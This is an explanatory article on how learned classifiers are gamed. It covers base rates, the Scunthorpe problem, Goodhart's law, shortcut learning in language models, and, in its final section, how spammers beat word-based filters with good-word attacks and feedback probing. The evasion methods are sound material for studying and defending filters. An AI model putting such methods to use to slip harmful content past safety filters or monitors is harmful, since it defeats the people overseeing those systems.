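# How simple learned classifiers are gamed, and what makes them harder to game

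## What a proxy classifier is and how its errors are counted

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. A spam filter sorts email into wanted and unwanted, a moderation system sorts comments into acceptable and hateful, and a chatbot's safety filter sorts requests into those the chatbot should answer and those it should refuse. In each case the operator cares about a target, which is a property that no program can observe directly, such as whether a message will harm the person who opens it. A proxy classifier is a trained model whose score the operator uses in place of a direct judgement of the target.

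People usually use a proxy classifier because they have too much material to review by hand. A careful reader might judge a message in ten seconds, and at that rate a million messages would take about 2,800 hours, more than a year of full-time work. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) gives an early example from computer security. It describes a hypothetical small site with a few tens of workstations that produce about a million log records a day. One security officer, who probably has other duties, would have to find the one or two attempted break-ins in each day's records.

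Speed matters as well. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) notes that a filter on a live chatbot must work with little delay, and suggests that a developer might run a small model in production and keep a larger, slower one for offline work such as cleaning training data. The live filter is therefore often less accurate than the best one the developer could run.

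People still judge the target itself, but only for a sample of examples, which they label harmful or harmless. Training fits the classifier to these labels, so the labellers' mistakes and the gaps in the sample carry over to the classifier.

### From features to a verdict

A classifier works on features, which are measurable properties of the input. In the simplest kind of model, each feature has a weight, and a fixed function converts the sum of the weights of the features present into a score between 0 and 1. For example, an invented mail filter starts every message at −1.0, adds 1.2 for a link and 0.9 for the word "urgent", and subtracts 2.5 if the sender is in the recipient's address book. A stranger's message with a link and the word "urgent" comes to 1.1, which the usual function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts to a score of 0.75. The same text from a known sender comes to −1.4 and scores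 0.20. Large neural networks compute their own features in many layers instead of taking them from a list, but most of them also produce a score like this.

To turn the score into a decision, the operator sets a threshold, and the filter flags any input that scores above it. At a threshold of 0.5, the hypothetical filter flags the stranger's message but passes the friend's; at 0.8, it passes both.

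Two kinds of mistake can follow. A false positive is a harmless input that the filter flags, and a false negative is a harmful input that it passes. Several measures summarise how often they happen:

- Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of harmful inputs that the filter flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the filter flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are harmful.
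- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right.
- F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), and is high only when both are.

A filter can avoid all false negatives by flagging everything, or all false positives by flagging nothing. UT Austin's lecture slides *Intrusion Detection* point out that the difficulty is avoiding both at once. Axelsson gives the example of a rule that calls everything with a large red nose a clown, which finds all the clowns but also mislabels Rudolph the reindeer.

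Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. Changing the threshold selects a different point on the same curve, while a better classifier has a higher curve. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

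### Why most alarms can be false

Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all inputs that are harmful, but the ROC curve and the area under it do not. Suppose a service carries one million messages, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are harmful. A filter catches 95% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless ones. It makes 950 correct flags and 9,990 false ones, so under 9% of its 10,940 flags are correct, which is its precision.

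The filter's accuracy is nonetheless 99.0%, but a filter that flagged nothing would score 99.9%. Even perfect recall would raise the filter's precision only to 9.1%, whereas a tenfold cut in the false positive rate would raise it to about 49%. Test results can hide the low precision, because on a test set in which half the messages are harmful, the same filter has a precision of 99%.

The table shows the same million messages at three thresholds. The rates are invented, but the pattern is typical.

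| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Harmful messages missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 5% | 990 | 49,950 | 10 | 1.9% |
| Middle | 95% | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 50 | 8.7% |
| High | 70% | 0.05% | 700 | about 500 | 300 | 58% |

The best row depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and who is harmed. If people review every flagged message, false alarms use up their time. At the middle threshold, they open more than eleven messages for each harmful one they find. If the filter blocks messages automatically, false alarms harm the senders, who may never learn why nobody answered.

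Axelsson assumed an even lower base rate of 2 in 100,000, with two intrusions a day each leaving traces in ten of that day's million records. Even a detector that missed nothing would then need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At the same false positive rate but with a recall of 70%, 58% of alarms would be real. He doubted that any detector could reach such rates, and he expected the security officer to learn quickly to ignore the alarms. He acknowledged that his inputs were educated guesses, but his conclusion doesn't depend on their exact values. When harmful inputs are very rare, the false positive rate largely determines how much anyone can trust a flag.

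Precision is also easier to measure than recall. An operator can measure precision by checking a few hundred flagged messages. Measuring recall requires finding harmful messages among those the filter passed, and at the middle threshold only 50 of those 989,060 messages are harmful, or about one in 20,000. Operators therefore tend to know much more about the harmless messages they block than about the harmful ones they let through.

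### Blind spots and gaming

All these measures are averages, so they don't show which messages are wrongly classified. In the example, the 9,990 false alarms could be scattered at random, so that every harmless message ran the same 1% risk. But suppose 10,000 of the harmless messages come from a patients' forum and the filter flags half of them. The forum then accounts for 5,000 of the false alarms, and the risk for other harmless messages drops to about 0.5%. The overall false positive rate is still 1%, but the patients run about a hundred times the risk that others do. Sending a message again won't help them, because its subject triggers the filter.

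A blind spot is a describable class of inputs, like the forum's messages, on which a classifier is wrong far more often than its average error suggests. François and colleagues give a real example from early versions of Perspective API, a Google service that scores comments for toxicity, which gave higher scores to comments containing words such as "Black", "Muslim" or "gay". They also cite findings that the service flags German text too often. A developer who looked only at the overall error rate would have missed both problems.

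The errors described so far occur without anyone trying to cause them. Gaming is changing an input so that the classifier's verdict changes but the target does not. For example, someone edits a harmful message so that the filter passes it, though it is as harmful as before. Anyone who finds a blind spot that lets harmful inputs through can use it repeatedly to game the classifier, and knowledge of it spreads. *What Made Scunthorpe Famous* (Smith, 2016) quotes the video-maker Tom Scott as saying that once one pupil knows how to get round a school's word filter, all of that pupil's friends soon know too.

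### The Scunthorpe problem

At its simplest, a classifier is a list of forbidden words written by hand. It has one kind of feature, the presence of a string of letters, and a single match is enough to flag the text. When the American internet provider AOL opened its service in Britain in 1996, residents of the English town of Scunthorpe could not register because the town's name contains an obscenity. Customer support told one of them toTreat his town as "Sconthorpe" when signing in. Smith, who relies on an online copy of the local newspaper's report, quotes a company spokeswoman as saying that AOL had renamed the town "in order not to cause offense" while its technicians worked on removing the block.

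Readers of the RISKS Digest (1996), a moderated forum on computer failures, discussed the incident within days. One pointed out that the new spelling replaced an embedded English vulgarity with its French equivalent. Another recalled that a theatre magazine of the early 1960s had printed the same English word with an "o", presumably to get it past the official censor of plays. AOL was in effect using the same old trick to game its own filter, since the new spelling changed the filter's result but nothing about the town.

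Such errors, now known as the Scunthorpe problem, have persisted. In 2004 Google's SafeSearch, a filter for explicit search results, was hiding the Sussex Archaeological Society because of the last three letters of "Sussex". Matt Cutts, a Google engineer, defended the filter by appealing to the trade-off described above. He said that Google sought the best balance of "precision, recall and safety" and that people who opted in were mostly willing to accept a cautious filter. Twenty years after the AOL case, Facebook would not let a band promote posts that named Scunthorpe. The Independent's *Facebook bans users from promoting posts with the word 'Scunthorpe' in them* reports that the band could get a post approved on appeal, but that last-minute announcements tended to be approved only after the concert.

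The filter can wrongly block a name and still let misspellings of it through. In May 2020, Twitter's anti-pornography filter kept Dominic Cummings, then the British prime minister's chief adviser, out of its trending topics during a week when he dominated the political news. Language Log's *The Scunthorpe effect rides again*, citing a report in *The Guardian*, describes how misspellings such as #cummnings trended instead. These got past the filter whether they were typos or deliberate.

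Matching whole words instead of strings of letters would have prevented the errors with Scunthorpe, Sussex and Cummings, but not the one reported in the ACLU's *AOL Censors Gay Video Titles, Finds "Buns" Acceptable but "Studs" Too Sleazy* (1995). AOL had banned the word "breast", and it relented after several days of protest by breast cancer patients. The filter had matched the right word but ignored the context, which a list of words doesn't include.

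A rule learned from data can do better here because it weighs many features together. Enough harmless evidence around a suspicious word can outweigh it, which never happens with a plain list. But a learned rule is harder to correct because nobody wrote it down. AOL's technicians could find the offending entry and add an exception, whereas an engineer with a trained model must usually collect new examples and retrain it, which may change its verdicts on inputs that had caused no trouble. Training can also produce rules that no one would have written. Google's model learned to treat "Muslim" as a sign of abuse because the word often appeared in abusive comments in the training data.

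### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for purposes of control. For a filter this means that a score which tracked harm while nobody had a reason to influence it will track harm less well once something depends on the verdict. (The popular version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", uses "target" for the number people aim at, which is here the proxy.)

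Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe a regulator who cannot observe the goal, sees only a proxy for it, and accepts every case in which the proxy reaches a chosen cut-off. That is a classifier with a threshold in all but name. They separate four ways in which the proxy and the goal come apart:

- Regressional: selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for the noise in it, as when a coach picks basketball players on height alone, the example in *Embedded Agency* (2019).
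- Extremal: strong selection leads into a region where the relation seen in ordinary cases no longer holds.
- Causal: the regulator's own intervention breaks the link, as when a teacher raises the grades and the pupils have learned nothing more.
- Adversarial: another party, with different goals, acts on its knowledge of the proxy and so causes the collapse.

Gaming a filter is the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, but the other three variants still matter because an adversary can cause any of them. Manheim and Garrabrant regard the regressional effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which optimizing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The paper proves that which form applies depends on the tail of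 the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how likely very large disagreements are. A filter's average error on ordinary messages gives little information about that tail, but the tail matters most when the score is under heavy optimization, whether by a spammer or, in the case of reward models, by a training process that uses the score to shape another model.

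## Why trained classifiers come to rely on surface features

Google's toxicity model learned to link "Muslim" with abuse through ordinary training, not because of a bug. A surface feature, such as a single word, helps a model match the labels whenever it is correlated with one of them, whatever the reason for the correlation. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls the resulting rule a shortcut: it does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. One image classifier in the survey recognised cows on grass but not elsewhere, because it had learned to detect the grass. Another network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because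 some hospitals have more pneumonia patients than others.

### Any feature that predicts the label lowers the loss

Training makes many small changes to a model's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how badly its scores fit the labels. Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss, which for each example is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label. Suppose half the comments in a training set are toxic, and a certain word occurs in 100 comments, of which annotators labelled 90 toxic. A model that ignores the word and gives each of the 100 a 0.5 probability of being toxic has an average loss of 0.69 on them. If it uses the word to raise that probability to 0.9, the average loss drops to 0.33. The drop is the same whether the word is an insult or merely came up often in the arguments from which the developers drew their data, because the loss depends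 only on the scores and the labels.

Once a classifier has reduced its loss using one feature, it learns less from the others. In a simple model that gives each word a weight, training on a toxic comment raises the weights of its words in proportion to the gap between the comment's score and 1. At a score of 0.5, the gap is 0.5. Once a single word has raised the score to 0.99, the gap is 0.01, so the weights of the other words rise by only a fiftieth as much. Geirhos and colleagues note that cross-entropy encourages neural networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor, and that a modified loss can force them to use all the available information.

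Deleting the unwanted feature may not help, because other features can carry the same information. Amazon trained a hiring tool on past human decisions, and it came to prefer men. According to Geirhos and colleagues, removing applicants' names would not have fixed this bias, since the model could infer gender from other details, such as the names of women's colleges.

### Simplicity bias

When several features predict the label, the loss alone doesn't determine which one a network will use. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied this choice with purpose-built datasets in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple models. The researchers call one feature simpler than another if a boundary based on it needs fewer straight pieces to separate the classes as well as that feature allows. If all positive examples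 have values above zero and all negative ones have values below it, the boundary needs one piece. If the classes alternate in five bands along the scale, it needs four.

In one experiment, researchers joined pairs of pictures, one above the other. Every image in the first class combined a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car, and every image in the second combined a handwritten 1 with a photograph of a truck. A standard network given only the photographs reached 95.4% accuracy. Four well-known network designs, trained on 50,000 of the joined images, all reached 100%. The researchers then shuffled either the photographs or the digits among the test images. Shuffling the photographs had no visible effect on accuracy, but shuffling the digits reduced it to chance, which showed that the networks had relied only on the digits.

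The networks still relied on the simplest feature even when more complex ones were more accurate. In a synthetic dataset, the simplest feature predicted the label 95% of the time, and each of the more complex features predicted it perfectly. The networks used only the simplest one and scored about 95% on the test set. When the researchers removed that feature, networks of the same kind reached 100% with the same amount of data, so neither network size nor a lack of data explains the lower score.

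For a filter, the effect on confidence may matter more than the lost accuracy. Shah and colleagues found that a network could stay highly confident when several complex features contradicted the simple one. An operator who raises the threshold to avoid false positives assumes that doubtful cases score lower than clear ones. If the score depends on one surface feature, a harmless message with that feature can score as high as a harmful one.

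It is unclear how far this carries over to real text. Shah and colleagues present the wider claim as a conjecture, and their explanation of real failures also assumes that misleading features are usually simple. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data because nobody had a general and rigorous definition of a feature. They give a definition and prove the bias, but only for networks with one hidden layer, which are much smaller than the language models in current filters. The assumption that misleading features are simple is at least plausible for words, because a single cut can separate comments that contain a given word from those that don't, but can't separate sarcastic comments from sincere ones.

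### Why the test score hides the shortcut

Developers normally test a classifier on examples held out of training. This catches a model that has merely memorised its training data, but it rarely catches one that relies on a shortcut, because developers usually create the training and test sets by splitting one collection of data at random. Any accidental pattern in the training set therefore also appears in the test set.

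Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a small network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training data, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit such data: classifying by shape, by number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by position. All three also do well on a test set from the same source. The network had learned to use position, but this became clear only when the researchers moved the shapes and its accuracy fell to chance. Nothing in the training data favoured shape, which people would expect the network to use, over position, and a larger sample from the same source would not have helped.

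The best-documented cases in text come from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) is definitely true, definitely false or possibly true given another (the premise). To build the datasets SNLI and MultiNLI, researchers showed premises to paid crowd workers, who wrote one hypothesis of each kind. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that workers often wrote false hypotheses by adding "nobody" or "no", or by mentioning a cat, since many premises described photographs of dogs, and wrote true ones by replacing "dog" with "animal". The example in the workers' instructions included the words "animals" and "outdoors", and both became signs of a true hypothesis.

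These habits, known as annotation artefacts, made it possible to do much of the task without the premise. Gururangan and colleagues trained a basic text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On MultiNLI's two test sets it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) reports that *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak and colleagues, 2018) found that such classifiers beat the most common label in six of ten datasets.

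To test whether better models use this shortcut, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test items into easy ones, which the premise-blind classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three leading models scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. Some of that gap could arise because the hard items are harder in other ways too, and the model had learned more than the artefacts, since 72.7% is still far above chance with three labels. But its overall score clearly overstated its ability.

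### HANS

A more direct check is to write examples on which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, did this for inference models with a test set called HANS. They suspected that models assumed a premise implies any hypothesis whose words all appear in it. This assumption often works, but "The doctors visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctors". HANS also tests two narrower versions of the assumption, one for hypotheses that repeat an unbroken stretch of the premise and one for those that repeat a complete grammatical unit of it.

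Training on MultiNLI rewards the word-overlap assumption, which is that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. Among the dataset's roughly 393,000 training examples, 2,158 supported this assumption and 261 contradicted it, so it was right in 89% of the cases where it applied. The exceptions were also weak evidence against it, because in 133 of them the premise contained a negation that the hypothesis lacked, and a model could handle those by learning a second shortcut about negation while keeping the first.

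One of the four models tested was BERT, a language model that Google had trained on a large body of general text. Researchers then fine-tune it, or train it further, on labelled examples of their own task. BERT scored 84.1% on MultiNLI but 0% on sentences with subject and object swapped, like the one about the doctors. Where the shortcuts fail, most of the four models' scores were below 10%, while guessing would give 50%. Three linguists averaged 97% on a sample of HANS. Crowd workers averaged 76%, but they did about equally well whether the shortcut gave the right answer or the wrong one, so the shortcut doesn't explain their errors.

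BERT could probably have done better with different training data. Earlier work had found that it could distinguish subjects from objects, and when McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples like those in HANS to its training set, it performed very well on HANS. Its MultiNLI score rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%, so the standard test gave almost the same result for a model with a severe weakness as for one without it.

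### Underspecification

Whether a classifier learns a shortcut or a better rule can also depend on chance. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, changing only random details of the training. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI's development set, but their scores on the swapped sentences ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes two groups among these models, one that used the grammar of the sentences and another that treated a sentence much like an unordered bag of words.

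*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with equally good test scores. Because the developer picks a model by its test score, random details of the training decide which of these models goes into use.

Underspecification is different from a conflict built into the data. In one such conflict, a network for diagnosing skin lesions came to rely on the ink marks that surgeons draw around lesions they think are cancerous. A mark can reflect knowledge that isn't in the photograph, so the most accurate model for that dataset has to use it, and every well-trained model will share the fault. With underspecification, a sound model with the same test score may exist, but the developer has no way of telling that it is better.

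To see how common underspecification is, D'Amour and colleagues trained a larger version of BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times. The 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on MultiNLI, but their ranking on it had almost no relation to their ranking on HANS (a rank correlation of 0.07). The researchers also used a sentence-similarity task to measure how closely the models linked occupations with gender, for example by comparing the similarity of "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking". The correlation between these gender associations and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models. Accuracy on the task was only weakly related to this correlation, so a model didn't need a strong gender shortcut to do well.

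In the experiments on simplicity bias, by contrast, every network relied on the same feature, probably because those datasets made one feature far simpler than the rest. A model that already represents grammar after training on a great deal of text has several usable rules available, and small chance differences in training can determine which one it uses. Routine retraining on the same data can therefore change a filter's blind spots while its reported accuracy stays the same. For this reason, D'Amour and colleagues treat the result of a test for such blind spots as a fact about one trained model, not about its design or training method.

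### Competency problems and a test for single words

HANS worked because its makers had guessed the shortcut in advance. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) offers a way to search for candidate shortcuts. It rests on the strong claim that in a task that requires understanding language, no single feature should give any information about the label. With two labels, this means that p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every feature xᵢ. The word "amazing" is common in favourable film reviews, but it also appears in sarcastic and negated sentences, so a competent reader judges by the combination of words. A task that meets this condition is called a competency problem. Real datasets don't meet it, and we can measure how far each word departs from it.

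If a word occurs n times, p̂ is the share of those occurrences with a given label and p₀ is the share expected if the word carried no information, then

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n).

The word in the earlier example occurs in 100 training comments, 90 of them toxic. With an expected share of one half, the denominator is √(0.25/100) = 0.05, and z = (0.9 − 0.5)/0.05 = 8. Chance alone would almost never produce such a value. But a careful test has to allow for the fact that, among the thousands of words in a dataset, some will look suspicious by chance. For the 28,000 words of SNLI, Gardner and colleagues used a strict correction that sets the threshold at a z of about 5.

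| Occurrences | Labelled toxic | Share | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 90% | 2.5 |
| 100 | 90 | 90% | 8 |
| 10,000 | 5,300 | 53% | 6 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 90% | 80 |

The third row shows why the test finds more than a search for striking words does. A very common word with a slight association with a label can pass the threshold when a rare word with a strong association doesn't. In SNLI, the two words with the highest z for the "possibly true" label were "for" and "to", which hardly anyone would have suspected. An expected share of one half is right only if half the training comments are toxic. If 10% are, the natural comparison is 0.1, and a word found in 100 comments, 90 of them toxic, has a z of about 27.

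Collecting more data in the same way makes the problem worse. Gardner and colleagues model biased collection as discarding, with probability r, each harmless example that contains the word. Of the remaining examples with the word, a share of 1/(2 − r) are toxic, which is 90% when r is about 0.89. Collecting a hundred times as many comments by the same process leaves that share at 90% but raises z from 8 to 80 (last row).

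A classifier will very likely learn to use a word with a z of 8, but this isn't guaranteed, because z describes only the data. Gardner and colleagues measured the effect on two fine-tuned language models by giving them one-word inputs and comparing the 50 words with the highest z for each label with the 50 lowest. On SNLI, the high-z words raised the probability of their label by 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points more than the low-z words did. On RTE, an inference dataset about a hundredth of the size, the difference was only 2.2 points. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural, and a model may treat the same words differently inside a sentence.

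### Whether large pretrained models still take shortcuts

Recent evidence is mixed on whether models trained on far more text than BERT, which is small and old by current standards, depend less on single words. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) examined the internals of a language model used as a text classifier. Some attention heads in the model's later layers, components that pass information between words, focused on the shortcut words and produced information about the label from them. In effect, the model produced a provisional label before it had processed the whole text. Disabling those heads greatly weakened the shortcut and did little harm to the rest of the classification.

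*Belief-Sim* (2026) found much less dependence on surface features. It used Llama, Qwen and Mistral models to simulate how susceptible different groups of people are to misinformation, then removed or altered known shortcut features and counted how often the predicted label changed. When only the classification layer on top of the model was trained, the label almost never changed. Training all the weights made changes somewhat more frequent, up to about 11% of labels for a Qwen model on one dataset. This suggests that the fine-tuning method matters as well as model size. However, the test covers only the shortcuts the researchers thought to remove or alter, so a model with a low rate may still rely on others.

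The same limit applies to *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025), which measured five known shortcuts in question answering. For one model of BERT's generation, accuracy fell by at least 11% on questions where the usual answer length didn't help find the answer, and by less than 1% where matching keywords didn't help. On five datasets from other sources, the same model's score fell from 89% to between 36% and 62%. The five shortcuts seem too weak to explain most of that drop, so a poor result on new data signals a problem but doesn't identify its cause.

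*UNMASK* (2026) tries to find surface patterns beyond those people have already noticed. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes patterns in words, structure or the relations between parts of the text. It must also write each pattern as a short logical expression that is true or false of any input. A program can then check the pattern exactly across a whole dataset, so the search does not rely on the language model to decide which texts fit.

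### When a surface feature is good evidence

Many surface features are valid evidence, and a classifier that ignored them would perform worse. Gardner and colleagues write that exploiting the link between "amazing" and praise is useful if the aim is to sort film reviews accurately, and misleading only if the aim is to find out whether a machine understands how people express opinions. Some of the artefacts in SNLI also reflect real knowledge, such as the fact that a dog is an animal. Gururangan and colleagues warn that removing the easy examples could prevent a model from learning such facts.

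The operator of a filter usually has the first aim. A high z is therefore a reason to look at a word, but showing that relying on the word is a mistake takes a further test. That depends on whether the feature's connection to the target will hold where the filter runs. The surgeons' ink was excellent evidence in the training photographs, but it would be missing in a clinic that ran the classifier before any surgeon had looked at the lesion.

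A company that sorts customer emails can reasonably rely on a surface feature, such as the word "refund", to decide which ones go to the billing department. Customers will keep using the word for the same reason, they gain nothing by avoiding it, and a mistake causes only a short delay. Relying on the name of a religion is much worse in a toxicity filter, because the errors fall repeatedly on the same people. In a spam filter, the words can be sound evidence on the day of training, but the sender chooses them and benefits from changing them.

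## How spammers got past word-based filters

The learned filters of the early 2000s judged mail largely by its words, but a spammer chooses every word of a message and can add any number of words to the offer. The programmer Paul Graham, who championed these filters, didn't mention such additions in *A Plan for Spam* (2002). He thought that judging mail by its words favoured the filter, and called the message the spammers' Achilles heel because they can get round any other barrier but still have to deliver their message.

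### The naive Bayes filter

The best-known filter of this kind is naive Bayes. To train it, a program counts how often each word turns up in mail that people have labelled spam and in mail they have labelled legitimate. For a new message, the filter then computes the log-odds of spam, which is the logarithm of the probability that the message is spam divided by the probability that it is legitimate:

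log-odds = ln(P(spam)/P(legitimate)) + Σ ln(P(word | spam)/P(word | legitimate))

The term before the sum is the prior, which depends only on the proportion of mail that is spam. The sum adds one weight for each word in the message, positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. The filter is called "naive" because it assumes that words occur independently of one another within each class. This assumption is false, since "mortgage" and "refinance" tend to appear together, but it reduces training to counting. It also means that a word has the same weight regardless of the words around it.

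Suppose half of all mail is spam, so the prior log-odds are ln(1) = 0. If "mortgage" appears in 9% of spam and 2% of legitimate mail, it is 4.5 times as common in spam, so its weight is ln(4.5), or about 1.5. "Cheap" is 2.7 times as common in spam and has a weight of 1.0. The operator sets the threshold at 1.0. An offer of a cheap mortgage scores 2.5, which means odds of about 12 to 1 that it is spam, and the filter blocks it. The spammer then adds two innocent words, "agenda" and "Thursday". Each is 2.7 times as common in legitimate mail and has a weight of −1.0. The score falls to 0.5, and the message passes with its offer unchanged.

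A learned filter is better than a blocklist like AOL's because it lets harmless evidence outweigh a suspicious word, and the two extra words exploit this.

The number of words a spammer must add also depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 1.0, one added word isn't enough, because the message still scores 1.5. If the operator raises the threshold to 2.0 to block less legitimate mail, one added word is enough to get the message through.

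### Disguised words and random words

Spammers took some time to find words that worked. In *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) reported that his filter still caught over 99.7% of spam a year after he first described it. He thought spammers could get past such a filter only by adding good words or using fewer bad ones.

Most attempts to hide bad words backfired. In Graham's filter, "Viagra" had a spam probability of 0.9848, or odds of about 65 to 1. The disguised form "V1agra" had 0.9998, or about 5,000 to 1, because legitimate mail almost never contains it. The gap would be smaller for most people, because Graham received a lot of legitimate mail about spam. Misspellings had defeated Twitter's filter in the Cummings case, but a filter that keeps learning treats each new misspelling as evidence of spam after a few examples, so a disguise helps only the first spammers to use it.

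Random words did little better, because most of those that spammers inserted had never occurred in Graham's mail, so his filter treated them as close to neutral. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, John Graham-Cumming (2006) describes a test of POPFile, a naive Bayes filter, that he had presented in 2004. He added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered versions got through.

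He had more success once he could tell which messages arrived. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had found a small set of words that would get a spam message past the filter. He considered the method impractical. It also relied on remote images to detect when the user opened a message, so a mail program that doesn't load them stops it. But the experiment showed that effective words existed and that the spammer's difficulty was finding them.

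Graham argued in 2002 that spammers would never find the most innocent words in a person's mail, because these are the names of friends and the vocabulary of a job, which differ from one recipient to the next. This is a good argument when the filter is trained on one person's mail. A large mail provider that trains one filter for all its users loses much of that protection, because the same words then get spam through to everyone.

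Graham thought only the remaining option, rewriting the pitch in less suspicious language, was likely to succeed, but that it was too much work for most spammers. Software couldn't do it for them, he wrote: "It would take AI to do that." Language models have since made such rewriting easy.

### How many good words a spammer needs

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured the effect of good word attacks on filters shared by many users. These attacks add words typical of legitimate mail to a spam message. The researchers trained their filters on 500,000 messages that volunteer Hotmail users had labelled before May 2004, and tested them on 10,000 messages that other users received in the first week of May. The filters used just under 290,000 features, most of them words and some taken from message headers.

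They compared naive Bayes with a maximum entropy filter (logistic regression). Both filters add up weights, but in naive Bayes each word's weight comes from that word's counts alone, while maximum entropy training adjusts all the weights together to separate the two classes as well as possible.

Lowd and Meek set both thresholds so that each filter flagged 10% of legitimate mail. That is far too many false positives for a working mail service, although some were messages that users had mislabelled. When the researchers briefly tried 5%, which requires a higher threshold, the filters were easier to attack, as the mortgage example would suggest.

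They then rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. Adding words whose weights sum to −1 therefore gets half of the blocked spam through. The table gives the number of words this takes and, in brackets, the number of test messages the attacker needed, if any.

| How the attacker chooses words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | Makes the score worse | Makes the score worse |
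| Common English words, best source | 898 | 845 |
| Words common in English but rare in spam, best source | 112 | 149 |
| Any good words found by testing | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| The best words found by testing | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so many spammers had already tried this that the average dictionary word had become a sign of spam. Adding common English words helped, but a spammer would have needed several hundred of them.

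Comparing ordinary English with spam worked much better. It requires no access to the filter, since anyone can collect both kinds of text, and with the best source of ordinary English for each filter, it cut the number of words needed to 150 or fewer. But the best source differed between the filters, and a spammer with no feedback wouldn't know which to use. News articles gave the best list against naive Bayes but the worst against maximum entropy, where the attacker would have needed 735 words. Online discussions were best against maximum entropy and worst against naive Bayes.

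With feedback, 30 words were enough against either filter. The attacker gets this feedback by sending test messages that the filter only just blocks or only just passes, and seeing which words change the verdict. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek prove that filters that add up weights can always be probed efficiently this way. Whether probing is worthwhile depends on how many people the filter serves. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting 10 million spam messages through, but even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. A filter that serves many people is therefore a more attractive target than a personal one, and it is also easier to attack.

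Graham-Cumming proposed denying spammers any feedback, which he called a trivial defence. This is harder for a public mail service, because an attacker needs only an ordinary user's access, and the service can't easily refuse that to a stranger. Lowd and Meek also considered a filter that deliberately gives some wrong verdicts, but an attacker can average out the noise by sending more tests, and the filter makes more mistakes on everyone's mail.

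### Accuracy and resistance are separate properties

Maximum entropy was the better filter by the usual measure, with 31% fewer false negatives than naive Bayes at the same false positive rate. But its most negative weight was −0.63, compared with −0.13 for naive Bayes. Two words with a weight of −0.63 would be enough to get the median blocked message through, whereas it would take eight words with a weight of −0.13.

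The higher accuracy and the extreme weights probably have the same cause. Maximum entropy training puts a large weight on any feature that helps separate the training messages, which improves accuracy as long as senders choose their words without regard to the filter. But these large weights are also the most useful ones for a spammer to discover. A standard test set contains only the mail people happened to send, so it measures the benefit of large weights but not the risk.

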